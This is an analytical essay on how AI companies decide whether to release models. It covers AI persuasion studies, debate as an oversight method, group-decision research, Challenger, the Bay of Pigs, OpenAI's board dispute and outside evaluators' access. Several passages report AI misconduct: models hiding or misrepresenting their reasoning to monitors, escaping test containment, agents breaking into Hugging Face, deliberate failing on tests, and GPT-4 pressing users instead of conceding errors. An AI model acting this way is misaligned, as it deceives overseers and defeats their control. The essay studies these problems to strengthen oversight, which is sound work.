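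Unlike an executive, these participants were talking to a stranger and had little at stake. Knowing more about the issue seems to reduce the AI's advantage only a little. Its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The models were also told to argue for a position, so the experiments provide no evidence that a model would campaign for its own release. Newer models may be even more persuasive. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a safety evaluation with about 9,000 participants in which more capable models posed a greater persuasion risk.

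### Holding the AI to human speed

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested a handicapped version of the AI. They made it wait as long as a debater would before replying, and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged about the same length as a debater's.

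| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

(This table compares each group with the AI in the same experiment, which is why the debaters' gap is larger than in the first table.)

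The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, and there is no sign that it found better arguments than the debaters.

The counts of factual claims fit this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

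This is strong evidence about one style of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this most effective. A system that relied on flattery, or on trust built up over months, might lose less of its persuasiveness under a word limit. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more, and only length matters for an executive reading a written submission.

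### Less persuasion, less information

If a system persuades by delivering information, limiting its persuasion also limits what the listener learns. Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and felt they had learned 11.8 points less, while their sense of being understood fell by only 6.8 points. An executive who allowed a model fifty words at a time would probably be harder to sway, but would also hear about fewer problems with the tests.

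The loss may be smaller than it feels, because some of what participants "learned" was wrong. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. A word limit therefore cuts both true and false claims, and the listener can't tell which are missing.

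People can't check claims as fast as a model produces them. If it takes ten minutes to check one claim, checking the 37 from a single conversation takes more than six hours. A company could therefore limit the unchecked claims that reach executives, rather than how much the system writes. The system could write at any length to specialists, who would check its claims and pass on the ones that held up, along with the evidence. Executives might learn more this way than from a short chat, without reading the system's own prose.

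The specialists would still hear the system's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people auditing it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose limits on contact with a system, including logs of its conversations that others monitor for manipulation.

### Questioning the system about its own answers

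An executive who doubts a model's answer may be tempted to ask the model to justify it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group did this while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is far weaker than current ones. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts.

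When the employees questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but did not change its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. When it did admit an error, it often presented the error as minor.

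This was only one task, and newer models may behave differently. Logs can show what a model wrote but are weaker evidence of how often its persistence changed someone's mind. With any model, though, checking an answer by questioning the system that gave it means relying on the same source twice. Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the output. If a model explains away a failed safety test, executives would do better to have an evaluator rerun the test than to ask the model a follow-up question.

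Checking each claim is not enough, because a system can mislead people by carefully choosing which true statements to make. It might accurately describe the twenty tests it passed and leave out the one that matters. Somebody also has to look for what the system left out, and another AI system could do this.

### How a debate works

In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question while a human judge decides which made the better case. The systems train by debating each other and are rewarded for winning. Irving and Amodei hope that the judge can pick the better argument even on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone, much as a jury chooses between expert witnesses.

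The method saves the judge work because the debaters argue only about the point on which they disagree. Suppose the case for releasing a model rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has 10,000 claims, far too many for a judge to check. But an opponent who knows where the flaw is can challenge one claim at each level, so after four exchanges the judge has only one bottom-level claim to check.

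In theory, debate lets a judge with modest resources settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. Buhl and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

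Irving and Amodei tested a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest system and a dishonest one each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the judge having only two digits to choose between. The debaters also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a system arguing in words can make things up.

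### What later tests found

Buhl and colleagues summarise the later experiments, in which people and language models acted as debaters. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text that a question was about. As of 2025, the experiments had not shown this benefit when the debaters were better at the task but had little or no extra information.

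These experiments are moderately encouraging for release decisions. Much of what executives lack is information, since they haven't read the test logs, and a debater could quote the relevant passage. But when the dispute is about whether a subtle technical argument is correct, the judge needs skill, and the experiments give less reason to think debate would make up for a lack of it.

The results also depend on what one compares debate with. In *AI 72 denying the future*, a critic discusses a test in which weaker judges oversaw stronger models. The critic argues that it is extraordinarily hard to get a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model, and that this trust fails when the judge is most needed. A researcher involved in the test replied that this was probably too strong. The results were "relatively mixed", and the experiment had used existing models without training them to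 debate.

Human trials revealed another difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In the example with 10,000 claims, the opponent has to know where the flaw is. If neither debater can find it, an opponent who picks a claim at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the flawed one. A dishonest debater can therefore avoid losing by making an argument so complicated that nobody can locate the mistake. Buhl and colleagues describe a newer format in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They believe this makes obfuscation a losing strategy, but only for questions where small changes in those estimates don't change the answer.

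### A debate about release

Buhl and colleagues would use debate to train a system that helps with AI research inside a company, where a few wrong answers do little harm. They count the stakes as low enough if ρ, the most harm a single decision can do, multiplied by *k*, the delay before retraining can correct the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If debate gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, a thousand research questions produce about ten mistakes, which later work can catch. Publishing a model's weights is a single decision that nobody can undo, so the same error rate means a 1% chance of a permanent mistake. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, which would include whether a risk is worth taking.

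A debate shouldn't settle whether to release a system, but it could be more useful for resolving the factual disputes behind that decision. Suppose a model failed four of ten hacking tasks. One debating system argues that the model lacked the skill, and the other points to a line in the logs where a tool crashed during one task. An evaluator can fix the tool and run that task again, so the executives don't have to trust either debater.

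If the system under review argues for its own release against a copy of itself, the copy might hold back its best objections. Buhl and colleagues worry about a similar problem in training, where models might avoid certain winning arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them. They don't yet know how to rule this out, and in 2025 they thought their approach could not yet support a strong argument that a system was safe. A model from another developer would be a more independent opponent, but the company reviewing its own system would have to run that model on isolated machines to keep the test results from the other developer.

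The company could also favour caution by giving the side arguing for release fewer words. In the earlier examples, releasing a dangerous system loses 100, while withholding a safe one loses only 10. A lower word limit would probably make that side less persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down as well as shortening its messages, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a word limit. Some good arguments for release would no longer fit, but losing them does less harm than being persuaded by a bad one.

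The judge may be the weakest part of a debate, even one with good rules. Irving and Amodei acknowledge that people might be poor judges because they believe what they want to believe. An executive who has planned a launch is an obvious example. Risk assessors who don't know the commercial plans would be better judges.

Several people could also share the decision. *The AI box box* discusses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI has to persuade one isolated person to let it out of confinement. The paper suggests giving the decision to a body that deliberates, like a legislature or a court. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of wrongly persuading any one person. If five people judge independently and the majority decides, its chance of success falls to 16%. But if it has a 60% chance of persuading each person, a majority vote raises its chance of success to 68%. Requiring all five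 to agree to the release would cut that to 8%, but would also let the most pessimistic member block it.

People who hear the same argument and then talk it over aren't independent, so these figures make the committee look better than it is. A company could make committee members more independent by keeping some of them away from the system altogether and giving them only claims that specialists have checked.

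## What happens when the people deciding are not told?

A committee that hears only what specialists have checked relies on those specialists to pass on everything important. But even when its members know all the relevant facts between them, they often fail to put those facts together. Psychologists study this with an experiment called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group gets part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

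### Splitting the facts among a group

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts, which other people had rated in advance as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A's profile had eight good facts and four bad ones, while B's and C's each had four good and four bad.

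In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each got a different two. They also read all of B's good points but only one of his four bad ones, so most of them started out preferring B. In a third set of groups, half the members got facts favouring B and the other half got facts favouring C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make members share more facts. Every group could have reconstructed all three profiles by talking, and the instructions warned students that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

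| | Everyone read everything | Split facts favoured B | Split facts favoured B or C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members who preferred A before the discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose members had different facts. Discussion strengthened the bias instead of correcting it. Where the split facts favoured B, his support rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Disagreement among members didn't correct the bias either. The seven groups with split facts that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

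Stasser and Titus explain this partly by sampling. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of eight, the chance for a fact that everyone knows rises to 94%, while the chance for a fact that one person knows stays at 30%. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before but no more of his bad ones, although their colleagues could have told them about several.

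Many later experiments have had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 of them, and *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their finding as groups being eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split. The summary does not make clear whether "eight times" compares probabilities or odds. If the fully informed students' success rate of 83% is the starting point, about 10% of groups with split facts would succeed if it compares probabilities, and about 38% if it compares odds, so the effect is large either way. Larger groups talk for longer, but they spend a greater share of the discussion on what everybody already knows.

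In the original experiment, a third of the fully informed students preferred B or C before the discussion, so the "best" candidate was partly a matter of taste. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this weakness by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people to find the best candidate. Their groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Talking more openly may not be enough, because people also hold on to their first impressions. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals some of the facts about several job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Those whose first facts had been misleading still rarely found the best candidate. An executive who has heard for a month that a model is performing well may therefore give less weight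 to a report of its failures than they would have at the start.

These experiments are worst cases by design. Stasser and Titus point out that splitting information should do little harm if each person's share has about the same balance of favorable and unfavorable facts as the whole. It does harm when the facts that only one person knows mostly favor the same conclusion.

This is a realistic worry in an AI company, because a need-to-know rule about dangerous capabilities mostly restricts alarming facts, while good news can circulate freely. Suppose all four members of an advisory group know that a model passed six standard tests, and each also knows of one worrying incident from a different confidential project. Each member may doubt that one incident outweighs six passes, but all four might object to the release if they knew about all four incidents. The group could fail to put the incidents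 together even if its rules allowed members to tell each other everything.

### Experienced directors do no better

Students choosing an imaginary president have little experience and nothing at stake, so Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose one of three candidates for a management job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each board member's sheet showed only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

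Five of the 47 groups reached no unanimous decision. Of the other 42, only eight (19%) chose the best candidate, though about a third would have done so by guessing. The task was easy for anyone who had all the facts. In a preliminary test, all eight directors who saw the complete profiles chose correctly.

The directors' confidence in their decision and their satisfaction with how they reached it were not significantly related to whether they were right. This matters for a board that relies on asking questions when something seems wrong, because its members may think a bad meeting went well.

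Coffeng and colleagues also tried two common remedies. In some groups, each director had to speak for one candidate, regardless of their own preference. In others, the directors filled in a table of every candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups that used either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups that used a procedure still felt they had weighed the pros and cons better.

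The directors had ten minutes to memorise their sheets, handed them back before the discussion and didn't know that their colleagues' sheets were different. A real board has papers in front of it and can postpone a decision. These differences suggest that an easy improvement is to let everyone keep the same full set of papers during the discussion. The experiments support this much better than they support a cleverer way of running the meeting.

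### Challenger

In the experiments, somebody in the room always knew the missing fact. In a large organisation, the people who know it may be several levels below those who decide. This was the case before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. All seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber springs back into shape more slowly when it is cold, and the temperature had been well below freezing the night before the launch.

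The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, described in its report that June how the warning was lost. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, argued with them. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. A senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections.

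NASA approved launches through a chain of four levels, with contractors at the bottom and headquarters at the top. The Marshall managers, one level above Thiokol, considered the problem solved and did not mention it to the two levels above them. According to the commission, the officials who approved the launch didn't know about the recent O-ring trouble, Thiokol's original advice, or its engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known.

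This could happen without anyone lying. Thiokol had formally withdrawn its objection and sent a signed page of reasons for launching, so anyone at Marshall who reported only the contractor's final position would have reported it correctly. But the officials did not know there had been a dispute. A summary that gives only an organisation's final position omits any earlier disagreement, and OpenAI's framework allows the same omission by not requiring the advisory group to pass on minority views.

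The people on the call also failed to use the data they had. When they argued about whether cold was dangerous, they compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and they saw no clear pattern because some of those were in warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. So even a perfect report of that evening's discussion would have understated the evidence that cold was dangerous.

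### The Bay of Pigs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US government deliberately kept its plan from people who could have criticised it, whereas nobody at NASA had set out to keep the officials ignorant. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100.

Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, was in charge of the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion, and his staff also judged its chances. The CIA did not officially tell its intelligence analysts about the invasion, though their director, Robert Amory, was a veteran of amphibious landings in the Pacific. Roger Hilsman, the head of intelligence at the State Department, asked to have his analysts study the plan's assumptions. In his memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967), Hilsman recalls that the Secretary of State, Dean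 Rusk, refused because the plan was too closely held. Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, complained in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that the need-to-know rule had shut out much of the government's expertise on Cuba and left the plan's advocates to assess it.

A need-to-know rule tends to exclude critics because it informs only the people needed to carry out the plan. In a beach landing, for example, pilots have to know where to fly, but the landing can go ahead without a sceptical analyst. Unless someone makes criticism one of the tasks, the rule will exclude critics even if nobody intends to silence them.

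The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, reached similar conclusions in an October 1961 internal report that stayed secret until 1998. He criticised the agency for not having experienced people outside the project appraise the plan, and for failing to tell the president that success had become doubtful. Bissell's directorate wrote a long rebuttal that put much of the blame on President Kennedy's decision to cancel air strikes. That dispute makes it hard to know how much the missing analysts mattered. They might have persuaded Kennedy to call off the landing, or he might have weighed their doubts against the CIA's confidence and gone ahead.

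The secrecy also did little to hide the plan from Castro. *The New York Times* reported on the exiles' preparations ten days before the landing, and Kennedy complained that Castro didn't need agents in the United States because he could read the newspapers. The secrecy still constrained the analysts who might have found the plan's flaws.

Kennedy also received some assessments in wording that hid their meaning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed an earlier version of the plan and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the general who led the review had meant odds of about 30%. A reader could easily take "fair" to mean better than even. Similarly, an executive in the earlier examples might be told that a system is "probably safe" when the chance of danger is 20%, more than twice the level at which release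 breaks even.

### What OpenAI's board said it was not told

In the best-known dispute of this kind at an AI company, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

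The earliest episode was the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had not heard about the launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter. She also alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

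Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected the former directors' claims in *The Economist* that month. Altman said that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a reason executives might have thought the launch too minor to mention, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody mentioned it. The launch changed how many people could easily use the model, which shows why a board might want to hear about access as well as capabilities.

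The second episode concerned a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did not get the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's new technology. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

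Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee in a hallway, while leaving a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

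The main facts about the Indian test are unusually well supported, because Microsoft admitted them against its own interest. What Altman knew about the test at the time of the meeting is much less clear. If he knew about it, he withheld something that directors overseeing safety would obviously have wanted to hear. The other possibility is that the information hadn't reached OpenAI's chief executive from Microsoft, in which case the board's problem was a weak reporting line.

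The third dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the joint safety board's approval. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that. It isn't clear from Hagey's account whether Altman misled Murati or misunderstood an earlier conversation. Murati could easily check the claim by asking the lawyer, but a board member who heard it in a meeting would have had less reason to check and might not have known whom to ask.

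The directors got some of their evidence about Altman from a long memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the memo only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever acknowledged that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

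So the directors who complained that information was withheld from them made their own decision partly on second-hand reports, without hearing Altman's answer. They had a reason for secrecy, but the secrecy meant that nobody who could have corrected a mistake in the memo knew what was in it.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

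Taylor cited the review in reply to Toner, but why the directors dismissed Altman is a separate question from whether he had told them what they needed to know. Directors could lose trust in a chief executive because of what he left out, without believing that any particular product was unsafe. OpenAI published the review's conclusions but not the report, so outsiders can't see what WilmerHale found about ChatGPT, the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo.

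### "Out of touch"

OpenAI's former directors had complained that the chief executive didn't tell them enough. By late 2026, employees were saying that the executives themselves didn't grasp the danger. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

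Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue also said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Her sources described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Evaluators can't pass on what a model has hidden from them, so this concealment affects everyone further up the chain of reporting.

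An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

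The two dozen sources are anonymous and are a small part of two companies with thousands of staff. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees who work with unreleased models have seen evidence that hardly anyone outside the companies has, and two dozen is a lot of sources for one article.

"Out of touch" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the executives never hear about the worst test results, that they hear about them in summaries that leave out what made them alarming, or that they know the details and are less worried than their staff. In public, at least, executives have acknowledged the general danger, though they could do so without knowing how a particular model behaved last week. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the companies to pace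 their work.

### When decision-makers know and go ahead anyway

These possibilities correspond to three different failures. Someone may withhold information on purpose, as the CIA did with its own analysts. Someone may fail to pass it on, as the Marshall managers did. Or the people in charge may receive it and not act on it. Only the first two are problems of information flow, and fixing them doesn't ensure that anyone will act.

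The Challenger disaster also involved inaction. In August 1985, five months before the accident, NASA headquarters received a briefing on the history of O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, yet the shuttle kept flying. For this reason, the House science committee disagreed with the commission later in 1986. It wrote that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors as the evidence mounted, rather than poor communication.

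Kennedy, too, heard some opposition. Schlesinger sent him memos against the invasion, and J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, denounced it to his face at a meeting two weeks before the landing. Kokotajlo complained that the test in India lacked approval, but he also said that the joint safety board, once it learned of the test, did nothing to stop Microsoft from expanding the new Bing.

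Failing to act on a warning isn't always a mistake. Some warnings are wrong, and an executive who cancelled every launch that worried someone might never launch anything. Outsiders can learn more from whether the executive addressed the warning. If an executive reads that a model broke out of its test environment, and writes down why the same thing couldn't happen after release, others can challenge that reason. If the executive writes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether they considered the warning and disagreed, ignored it, or never read the report.

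Fully informed executives may also release a system because the risk is worth taking for them, even though it isn't for other people. The firm in the earlier example, which bears only a fifth of the harm, is in this position. More briefings wouldn't change such a firm's decision, but greater liability or a regulator with the power to refuse the release might.

The benefit of better reporting therefore depends on what decision-makers do with a warning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody deliberately withholds an alarming result and, if nobody does, a 70% chance that it is passed all the way up. The result then reaches the decision-makers 63% of the time.

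| Chance that decision-makers act on a warning they receive | Chance that they act, with current reporting | Chance that they act, if every warning reaches them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 90% | 57% | 90% |

Perfect reporting adds 33 percentage points if the decision-makers nearly always act, but only 7 if they rarely do. These probabilities will probably change too. Employees who see executives ignore several warnings will probably put less effort into the next one, and managers may stop forwarding problems that have never delayed a launch. In 1985 Marshall formally listed the O-ring problem as a reason not to fly, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. By January 1986, its managers were used to treating a known danger as something they could settle themselves.

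## What do outside evaluators and regulators get to see?

Outsiders can sometimes make a company act on a warning that its executives would set aside. A regulator can fine the company, and an outside evaluator can publish a critical report. But both get most of their evidence from the company, so they have much the same problem as a board that relies on its chief executive.

### How limited access misleads evaluators

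*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Too little of any of these can make an evaluator miss a dangerous capability or see one that isn't there. The table gives examples of both errors.

| What the evaluator lacks | Possible false reassurance | Possible false alarm |
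| --- | --- | --- |
| Any access before release | Filters on the public product hide what the model can do | A flaw in the product's settings looks like a flaw in the model |
| A version without safeguards | The model refuses a task, and the evaluator concludes that it can't do it | (Unlikely) |
| Details of the safeguards | The evaluator never tests the weakest filter | The evaluator breaks the bare model, unaware that customers will get a well-protected one |
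| Reasoning records (the text a model writes while working on a task) | The model fails on purpose, and nobody sees why | A misread instruction looks like sabotage |
| Internal test results | The company reports only its most favourable runs | The evaluator reports a problem that the company has already fixed |
| Interviews with staff | Nobody mentions the test that the team dropped | Nobody explains that a strange log came from a deliberate experiment |
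| Time | The evaluator runs only standard tests | The evaluator can't rerun a test that went wrong |

Even an evaluator who can question the model freely may miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer, but if a million users ask, about 1,000 of them will get it. Some companies have let outsiders see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. With these, an evaluator can detect a dangerous answer that is only a few words long without waiting for the model to give it.

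Charnock and colleagues call this "grey-box" access, a term that also covers retraining the model on the evaluator's own data. With "white-box" access, an evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings, which sometimes exposes behaviour that questioning misses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a model whose weights were secret.

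Developers can also give evaluators very little information. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation like this discloses almost nothing secret, but METR had to take it on trust and could not tell from it whether OpenAI's own tests were any good.

Companies have often been least generous with time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and they won't reveal hidden behaviours that only white-box tests can find.

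A few extra days can give outside investigators a more complete record on which to base their findings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

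Six days was still not much time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could already give outside evaluators grey-box access, detailed descriptions of internal tests and at least 20 business days to do their work, without serious security risks. Their paper is a classification and doesn't measure how often each gap in access leads to a mistake, so a company deciding what to offer first would have to guess which gap matters most.

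### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who learns something important may not be free to publish it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of the firms they work with, but those firms aren't usually trying to inform the public about the company's risks.

A company's right to block an evaluator's report distorts the public record even if everything published is true. Suppose evaluators review 100 models and find serious problems in 30. If the companies block half of the critical reports, the public sees 85 reports, of which 82% are favourable, although only 70% of all the reviews were. A reader who knew that 100 reviews had begun could at least ask about the missing 15. Evaluators should therefore announce each review before they know the result.

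METR accepted a weaker arrangement in a pilot in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR writes that participating companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

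Evaluators may also censor themselves because they need the company to invite them back, and no rule about redactions would remove that pressure. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

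Employees can feel a similar pressure. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Colleagues who believe him will probably be more guarded when answering evaluators' questions, whether or not he is right.

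### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, and has usually seen more than the public. For a pilot that year, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In reviewing a 2026 report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions, including how much they covered and whether the stated reasons for them were sound.

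METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which deals with the danger that AI systems will speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other unpublished data.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

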